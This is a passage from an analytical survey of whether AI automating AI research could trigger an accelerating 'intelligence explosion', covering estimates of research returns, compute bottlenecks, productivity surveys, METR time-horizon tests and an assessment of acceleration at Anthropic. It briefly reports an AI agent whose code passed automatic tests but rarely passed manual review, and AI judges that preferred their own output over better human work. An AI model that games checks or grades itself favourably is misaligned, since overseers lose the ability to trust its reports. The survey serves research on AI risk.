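Ord's discussion of measurement weakens this argument, at least for the games. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about 10 to 1, and one rated 800 points above has odds of about 100 to 1. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds, and neither scale is obviously the right measure of skill. Ord also shows that switching between a quantity and its logarithm can change whether growth looks faster than exponential, but not whether it reaches infinity.

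Models of efficiency avoid the problem of measuring intelligence, but Thorstad could fairly answer that the singularity hypothesis is about more intelligent machines, not a larger workforce. Anyone arguing that a larger workforce would lead to more intelligent machines still has to show that the extra researchers would find ways to make AI more capable as well as cheaper.

The answer to his point about the burden of proof also depends on which claim we are testing. The claim that acceleration will continue until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice would need strong evidence, which these models don't provide because they hold λ and β constant over a range that nobody has observed. The claim that there will be a temporary acceleration, or a large one-off speed-up, needs much less. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still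 bring a decade of progress. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches a similar view of the philosophical criticism, judging the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but a short period of rapid, safety-relevant improvement credible.

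## Estimates of the returns to AI research

Whether progress from automated AI research would speed up or slow down depends largely on *r*, the returns to research effort. The only evidence about *r* comes from years when people did nearly all the research. When algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every eight months and effort doubles every year, efficiency doubles 1.5 times for each doubling of effort, so *r* is 1.5.

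Because algorithmic efficiency can't be observed directly, researchers usually measure how much AI models have improved, subtract the improvement that extra training compute would explain, and attribute the rest to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure technological progress, as the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. The improvement attributed to algorithms can include the effects of things few people would call algorithms, such as better training data.

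Research effort is also hard to measure. A count of published authors misses company researchers who don't publish, while a company's headcount includes its sales staff and leaves out the academics whose ideas it uses. Small errors matter because many estimates of *r* are close to 1. Suppose efficiency and measured effort both double every year, so that *r* seems to be 1. If effort really grew by 80% a year, *r* is 1.18 and progress would accelerate after automation, but if it grew by 120%, *r* is 0.88 and progress would slow.

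Dividing one growth rate by the other can also mislead when growth isn't steady. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho concluded in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) that this shortcut probably overstates the returns substantially for computer chess. They estimated those returns at about 0.83. Computer chess had the best data of any field they studied, but even there they couldn't rule out that progress had attracted research effort rather than resulted from it.

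### Estimates from several fields

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew on these results in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They gave most weight to computer vision, where the central estimate of *r* was 1.4. For an outside comparison, they looked at algorithms of all kinds, which typically became 28% more efficient each year. The numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an *r* of about 4. They advise particular caution with that figure.

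Eth and Davidson then adjusted for progress that the data leave out. They thought improvements made after a model's main training, such as giving it tools or better instructions, might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss, might double it again. Their best guess was then between 1 and 4. But all the evidence came from a period of fast-growing compute, when researchers could keep discovering methods that work only in larger models. To allow for fixed hardware, they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2.

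These adjustments are judgements, and they change the estimate about as much as the data do. The final range also includes both slowing and accelerating progress. Suppose the first doubling after automation takes a month and researchers never duplicate one another's work. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the first three take seven months and the fourth takes another eight. If *r* is 2, the first ten doublings take a little over three months.

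Later in 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made new estimates for three subfields of AI, including language models. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues rely on these estimates, which the table compares with the earlier results, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Field | *Estimating Idea Production* | Ho and Whitfill |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) |
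| Computer vision | 1.4 (0.82–2.42) | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 (0.46–3.67) | (0.38–2.71) |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | |
| Solving logical constraints | 3.5 (1.28–6.90) | |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 (0.25–3.10) | |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The range for language models, the most relevant field, is entirely above 1, but it doesn't capture all the uncertainty, so it is weaker evidence for an acceleration than it appears.

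Ho and Whitfill have serious doubts about their own figures. They measured effort by counting the people who published in each field, which leaves out researchers in other fields whose ideas contributed to progress. For example, modern language models depend on residual connections, which carry information past some of a network's layers. That idea came largely from computer vision, so a count of language researchers omits the people who developed it. They also had only an average rate of efficiency growth for each field, not yearly figures, so they had to assume that the rate of progress was constant.

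The estimate for language models depends heavily on how effort is measured. When Ho and Whitfill measured effort by combining OpenAI's staff and compute instead of counting authors, they found that it grew about 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency grew about threefold a year, so *r* was slightly below 1, which is half the estimate in the table. But the company measure leaves out academic research. If academic effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's, including it would raise *r*.

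### From an estimate to a timetable

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's figures to forecast that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI took over all the research and nothing else held progress back. They average the estimates for the three subfields, which gives a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and an *r* of about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency then makes progress about 1.31 times as fast, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace for training efficiency, and the first nine take 17 months in total. By then, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

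The calculation assumes that *r* stays constant and that neither compute nor data runs short. It also assumes that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, although more efficient training gives a company more capable systems rather than more systems. Chan and colleagues call this assumption potentially questionable.

The value of λ is at least as doubtful. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists normally assume that λ is at most 1. The data determine the ratio of λ to β much better than either number alone. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, therefore uses a ratio of 1.25 from earlier studies and sets λ at 0.4, which gives a β of 0.32.

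Those values give an *r* only slightly below Chan and colleagues' figure, but a very different timetable. If the first doubling again takes 4.5 months, progress takes just over six years and about 42 doublings to become ten times as fast. That many doublings would be a more than trillionfold gain in efficiency, and software might well reach its limits first. So even if *r* is around 1.3 or 1.4, we can't tell whether the acceleration would be dramatic or barely noticeable.

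The forecast is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and ignores the initial jump in the size of the workforce. If that jump shortened the first doubling to one month, Chan and colleagues' figures would imply a tenfold increase in pace in less than four months.

### Whether more thought can replace compute

All these timetables assume that research effort grows with the number of AI researchers, even though the compute for experiments stays fixed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) treats labour and research compute as separate inputs and estimates the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one can replace the other.

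If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute, and the usual condition on *r* applies. If σ is below 1, even an unlimited number of researchers can speed up research only by a limited amount. Progress can then keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is that *r* multiplied by labour's share of research effort exceeds 1.

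Even a borderline estimate counts against an intelligence explosion, given compute's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of this spending, which leaves a third for labour. Multiplying their estimates of the returns by that third lowers them from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. None of their central estimates for the three subfields stays above 1.

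Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded to changing prices. If wages rise relative to the price of compute and companies then use much more compute per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. They gathered 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google's DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The baseline specification counts all research compute equally, regardless of the size of the company's best models. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff, and companies used far more of it per employee, which gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. If this estimate is right, researchers can easily make up for scarce compute.

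The alternative specification counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest training runs. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers might need bigger experiments as models grow. If the price of computation falls by three quarters while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, an experiment as large as that run will cost 25 times as much, even though an experiment of fixed size will cost only a quarter as much.

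On this view, companies kept paying for large experiments even as their cost rose faster than wages, as if researchers couldn't do without them. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without also running more large experiments.

The two estimates give opposite answers because they make different assumptions about which experiments matter, and there are reasons to distrust both. If the baseline were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but it reversed the answer. The baseline is also sensitive to how compute prices are measured, since σ fell to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, in one check with a different measure.

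The frontier estimate has the weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no records of research compute over time, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, which amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The one-third ratio came from a news report about OpenAI in 2024, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments rather than final training runs. An error in the ratio would matter only if the true ratio changed over time, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

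Eth and Davidson give two reasons to think researchers could work around a shortage of compute. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

The first reason doesn't help if experiments have to keep up with the frontier. Chan and colleagues point out that more efficient algorithms improve the largest training runs as much as the experiments, so the gap stays the same. The second reason would still help, because if AI researchers learned to draw the same conclusions from experiments a tenth of the size, a company could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same hardware. Much of the compute dispute therefore depends on how much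 better researchers can get at extrapolating from small models, which a company could test directly.

A compute bottleneck could also allow a very large speed-up before it stopped the acceleration. In the post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a standard formula in which σ is about 0.83. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about 30 times as fast, but that would still fit decades of progress into a year or two.

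The limit is very sensitive to σ, though. If compute and labour start out equally important, the same formula gives a maximum speed-up of 32 times when σ is 0.83, four times when it is 0.67 and twice when it is 0.5. Economic models of automation commonly use values in this range, but these mostly come from studies of factories and offices, and there is no good estimate for AI research.

### Efficiency and capability together

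The models behind most estimates of *r* also treat better AI as equivalent to more AI. In the standard equation, some number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Karthik Tadepalli finds this implausible, and his model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates what AI systems can do from how efficiently they do it.

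In this model, research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster, but the tasks left to people still limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the company has the same number of AI workers to cover more tasks. For example, if it has enough compute to run 1,000 AI workers and AI learns to do twice as many kinds of task, the same 1,000 workers have twice as many to cover.

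Each kind of progress therefore needs its own version of *r*, and the smaller one determines whether progress eventually accelerates. Tadepalli estimates efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these growth factors, 0.92 by 0.86, gives an *r* of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Lowering the central estimate by about 6% would bring it to the threshold of 1.

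Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so measuring capability takes more steps. Tadepalli starts from the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli infers from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the working hours that AI couldn't previously handle. He attributes 46% of the growth in the time horizon to software and the rest to growing compute.

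The resulting estimate for capability is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. At the central value, each doubling of research effort raises the limit imposed by human-only tasks about elevenfold. This high value depends on Tadepalli's figure for how working time is spread over long tasks, which comes from just 15 test tasks that took people more than four hours. Including every task longer than an hour would have lowered the estimate to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks.

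Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain input from a plausible range. Both conditions held in 49% of them, so progress accelerated. Only capability improved fast enough in 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations.

He warns that the 49% figure depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model also leaves out compute for experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's frontier specification is right, an intelligence explosion is much less likely than the simulations suggest. But the model may also leave out a way for progress to accelerate, because it treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only a gain in efficiency.

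Knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Progress accelerated in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency growth rates and in none of those with the slowest fifth.

### The gain from each capability point

Cunningham and colleagues analyze a feedback loop instead of listing tasks. More research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. They ask how strongly each part of the loop responds to the one before, and express each response as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The product of the three elasticities is the strength of the whole loop, which can sustain an acceleration if the product is above 1.

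The first number, *r*, is about 1 because efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The estimate of the second number uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many AI tests on one scale. Judging by how scores rise with training compute, tripling efficiency adds about seven points. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort, which requires each point to raise effort by roughly 15%.

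Nobody has properly measured how much productivity rises as AI models become more capable, so this estimate relies on a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8, released by Anthropic in 2026, scores 16 points higher than the company's best model of February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. AI probably gave little help at the start of the period, so productivity rose about fourfold over the 16 points, or about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, it would have had to rise roughly tenfold.

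The true figure may be lower, since Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is very likely an overestimate. If productivity only doubled, the gain was about 4% per point. Speeding up the staff's work also raises total research effort by a smaller factor, because experiments need compute as well.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues likewise expect newer systems to be approaching the threshold.

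The threshold is also uncertain. One recent estimate puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year rather than threefold. If only that figure changes, *r* is about 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. Their conclusion that the loop is still too weak therefore depends on which estimate of efficiency growth they use. Effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

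### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the estimates of efficiency growth. The table shows the *r* that each estimate would imply if research effort grew 2.4-fold a year, as in Tadepalli's calculation. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns from large amounts of text.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly efficiency growth | Implied *r* |
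|---|---|---|
| Gains that don't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.5 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.3 |
| All stages of development | 3.5-fold | 1.5 |
| All stages, a 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.7 |

Some of these estimates cover only pretraining, so they leave out later improvements, including those that taught models to reason step by step. Estimates for all stages include these improvements and should therefore be higher, but the two in the table differ from each other almost as much as they differ from the other estimates. Cunningham and colleagues note that outsiders have had little reliable information about training compute since 2024, which makes recent progress especially hard to measure.

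The low figures come from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but nearly all of it came from changes that help more as compute grows. Only about a 2.6-fold gain didn't depend on scale. If most algorithmic progress depended on growing compute, estimates from those years greatly overstate what AI researchers could achieve with fixed hardware.

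This may be the best empirical reason to doubt the higher values of *r*, though it isn't decisive. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected more compute every year. With fixed compute, they would have had more reason to look for methods that improve small training runs, as academic groups already do. The historical record can't show how well they would have succeeded.

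The studies also differ in whose effort they count. The number of staff at leading companies has more than doubled each year since late 2022, but Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the sector have grown by only about 23% a year. If the leading companies' progress drew equally on everyone in the sector, his efficiency figure would imply an *r* of about 4.4 instead of 1.07. That estimate is surely too high, because few outsiders can test ideas on the largest models. But counting only the leading companies' staff wrongly assumes that outsiders contributed nothing.

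Estimates of *r* also depend on whether researchers count growth in compute for experiments as part of effort. Including it, as Ho and Whitfill did with OpenAI's data, gives a lower *r* than counting only staff. But the staff-only figure credits staff with some of what the extra compute achieved, and it would be misleading about a future in which compute stopped growing. Two studies can therefore report different values of *r* even if they agree on the facts.

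### What companies could publish

AI companies already hold much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, which would help outsiders estimate recent efficiency growth. This may be the most valuable of their requests, given Tadepalli's result about where the uncertainty lies. They also ask for efficiency estimates at several model sizes, which would help show how much of the progress depends on scale.

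Their other main request is a breakdown of research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, including how each has grown. Ideally, companies would report researchers separately from other employees. Figures for total spending would also help, but only with a price index, because chips get cheaper while salaries rise. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report the split between staff, experiments and AI labour. Voluntary disclosure has been patchy, and a company has little reason to show its rivals how it divides its budget.

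Even complete accounts wouldn't show how well labour can replace compute. To measure this, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and compare their progress. This would be expensive with human teams, but AI systems could replace some of the people. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Their answers would partly be guesses, but Whitfill and Wu had to infer how well labour replaces compute from 27 observations and an assumed ratio.

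## Measured effects of AI on AI research

AI companies haven't published the full accounts of research spending that economists want, but they have begun to publish figures on how their staff use AI. The most quoted figure is the share of code that AI writes, which covers only one part of a researcher's job. The share of research work that AI completes without close supervision measures how much of the whole job people can delegate. Productivity per researcher measures how much more a person gets done with AI than without it. The pace of AI progress is how fast the models improve, and it is the only one of the four that directly measures an acceleration.

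AI can write most of a company's code while the company's models improve hardly any faster. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, ten of them writing code, and AI starts writing 80% of that code. This saves eight hours, but the researcher spends three hours checking the results. The same work now takes 35 hours, so productivity rises by 14%. Suppose also that labour accounts for a third of research effort and compute for the rest, and that σ, which measures how well one can replace the other, is 1. With compute fixed, research effort then rises by about 4.5%. If better software produces half of AI progress and growing compute the other half, the models improve only about 2% faster.

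The example understates how useful AI is, because today's systems also find bugs, run experiments and analyse results. But it shows how many steps separate a statistic about code from a claim about progress.

### Code and unsupervised work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code accepted into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits in January 2025, shortly before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code rather than what they achieve.

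Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code with very little value. Some of the extra code is useful but would never have been a priority. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic gives the fixes as an example of work that otherwise wouldn't have been done, so they didn't save the company four years of an engineer's time.

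Anthropic also measures the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This figure is more informative than the share of code because it covers research as well as programming and excludes work that people had to supervise closely. But it still depends on how the company divides its work into pieces and how it weights them.

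If the 26% of work delegated to AI took no human time, people would still have to do the other 74%, so the company could do about 1.35 times as much work. The true gain could be much larger because AI also speeds up much of the supervised work, but most of that gain would have to come from people working with AI rather than from AI working alone.

OpenAI and Google have published less exact information. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that practically all parts of the company use AI, and that agents help to train, evaluate and secure its future models. Google says that AI plays some role in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas. Neither statement specifies what share of the work AI does. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute used for internal coding is more precise, but it measures the compute used for AI labour, not what that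 labour produces. Without the starting share, we can't tell whether the new share is large.

### Experiments and surveys on productivity

In the best-known experiment on AI and productivity, experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. METR ran the experiment in 2025 with 16 programmers and a total of 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Afterwards, the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

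The programmers already knew their projects well, which probably left less for AI to contribute, and the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's. When METR (2025) ran an AI agent from that period on a small set of the trial's tasks, the agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date as an estimate of AI's effect on programmers. The gap between the effect they believed AI had and the measured effect is still a good reason to distrust surveys.

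In METR's 2026 follow-up, programmers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though both results were compatible with no effect. These figures probably understate the benefit, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI are the most likely to be missing from a trial of this kind. The experiment has become hard to repeat because many programmers now expected so much from AI that they were reluctant to take part, or to submit tasks that they might have to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation further.

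So most recent evidence comes from surveys. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold. The fourfold gain at Anthropic, used to calculate the strength of the feedback loop, comes from a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

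METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and thought its results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The March poll was larger, but respondents still had to imagine how they would have worked without tools they use every day.

Even a correct answer would not show how much faster the models improve. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research finds this hard to believe and guesses that a roughly fivefold speedup of all staff's work would be enough.

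Much of this difference could come from the share of research effort each side attributes to labour. In the example at the start, software progress must become three times as fast for overall progress to double. That takes a 27-fold gain in productivity if labour accounts for a third of research effort, but only about a 5.2-fold gain if it accounts for two thirds. A fourfold gain would speed up overall progress by about 30% in the first case and 76% in the second. Neither side necessarily reasoned this way, but the calculation shows that a better survey alone couldn't settle the disagreement.

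### Longer tasks and contests with experts

Tests of what AI can do on its own avoid the problem of self-reports. The most widely used measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human expert if a model can complete it in half of its attempts. The horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for a Claude model released a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. For Mythos Preview, METR estimated at least 16 hours, close to the longest horizon that METR's tasks could measure.

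That limit matters because a test with too few hard tasks can't show that progress has sped up. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes how METR had already tried to raise it in January 2026 by increasing the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Metavert also says that the time horizon for success in four out of five attempts is always much shorter, and is a better guide to how much work people can delegate without checking it.

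*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, estimates that the time horizon has grown about tenfold a year in recent years, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' compute. If that is right, much of the faster growth came from a rapid, one-time expansion of a new kind of training from a small base.

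AI systems do best against human experts when a computer can check each attempt. Anthropic asks every new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues report that, across companies' own tests, AI generally beats people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but often fails at complex debugging. GPT-6, which OpenAI released in September 2026, still failed some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

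In a more open-ended test, Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to find ways for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed all their experiments themselves and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of compute.

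But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The difficulty of transferring results to larger models also underlies Whitfill and Wu's frontier estimate. Even many such successes would do little for AI progress if most of them failed at full scale.

### Research judgement

Choosing what to work on and recognising which results matter are harder to test because nobody can score them automatically. Anthropic found 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. The best model beat the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

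Anthropic chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so these percentages don't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. The improvement over five months is more meaningful, if the judge was fair.

There is some reason to doubt that Anthropic's judge was unbiased. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that when Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own staff's work, models preferred their own output to better work by people. Anthropic's judge was given the outcome of each session, so it may have been less biased. A panel of human judges could check this on even a few dozen of the 129 cases.

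Epoch AI's test also measures judgement more directly. The tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) come from the group's regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and require models to gather context and use tools. Staff grade the results by the standards they apply to one another. In November 2026, none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

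On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had difficulty identifying the most important findings. These weaknesses would matter a great deal in AI research. When a model makes a program 52 times as fast, it can try thousands of changes and keep the ones that work. It gets no such feedback when planning a research project, so it has to recognize without it that its first plan is mediocre.

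GPT-6.2 Astra earned 65% of the available marks on average and Claude Fable 5.2 earned 82%, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A gain of several points on the index could therefore improve research assistance a lot or hardly at all. The marks are also hard to interpret, because a report that gets 82% of the details right but misses the main finding may be worth very little, or a supervisor might be able to fix it in ten minutes.

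Epoch AI mostly studies AI rather than building it, and its results cover only a few tasks. They are weak evidence about how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers, who can correct a model as it works, but better evidence that companies can't yet do without human researchers.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The most direct evidence of an acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The outside evaluators worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

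METR's estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or the company may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

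The choice of starting date can change the estimated acceleration even more. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Anthropic's estimates from spring 2026. If the faster period begins with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86-fold. If it begins with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28-fold. The second estimate depends on a single jump over two months, so it is probably a poor guide to the underlying pace. METR had several more months of data, but its period of faster growth still lasted only about a year.

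Progress can speed up for reasons other than automation. Epoch AI found that the best score from any company began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies developed models that reason step by step and began to use more reinforcement learning. AI was writing very little of Anthropic's code then. METR's baseline starts a month before that change, so the doubling METR found seems to have come on top of the earlier speedup.

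Growth in a combined figure can also speed up even if no single company's growth does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so growth in the total sped up as Anthropic's share increased. Growth in the best score from any company could speed up in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead. METR's estimate for Anthropic alone avoids this problem.

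METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If so, AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR considers this estimate highly uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers reported early signs that this might change. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

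A 1.8-fold speed-up would fit the fourfold productivity gain fairly well if labour accounts for about two thirds of research effort. If labour accounts for only a third, either the staff had become far more than four times as productive by October or the test scores overstate how much the models improved. The scores might well overstate it, since METR's conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, which are also the easiest tasks for companies to train their models on.

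Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. The removed evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which would show better than any other figure whether the returns to research are high enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

Anthropic's public statements had also been more cautious than its private ones. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk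 Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

### Rival readings of the same figures

People who accept all these measurements can still disagree about what will happen next. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts to discuss the automation of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some observers saw the early stages of the feedback loop Good described. Others thought AI tools were more like modern programming languages or spreadsheets, which saved people enormous amounts of work without starting an intelligence explosion. Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress towards a high degree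 of automation or slower progress that would level off much earlier.

Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the dispute, because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works. They distinguish engineering tasks, such as writing code and fixing crashed experiments, from scientific tasks, such as forming hypotheses and deciding which experiments deserve compute. If AI writes 80% of the code, people who think progress comes mostly from engineering will see this as a sign that AI has automated much of what matters. Those who think progress depends on choosing the right experiments also expect AI to reach that share, but they expect a plateau to follow once engineering is no longer the bottleneck.

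One workshop participant had used AI to create about a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself. This work by AI contributes directly to the development of later models, but a person had decided that the environments were worth making.

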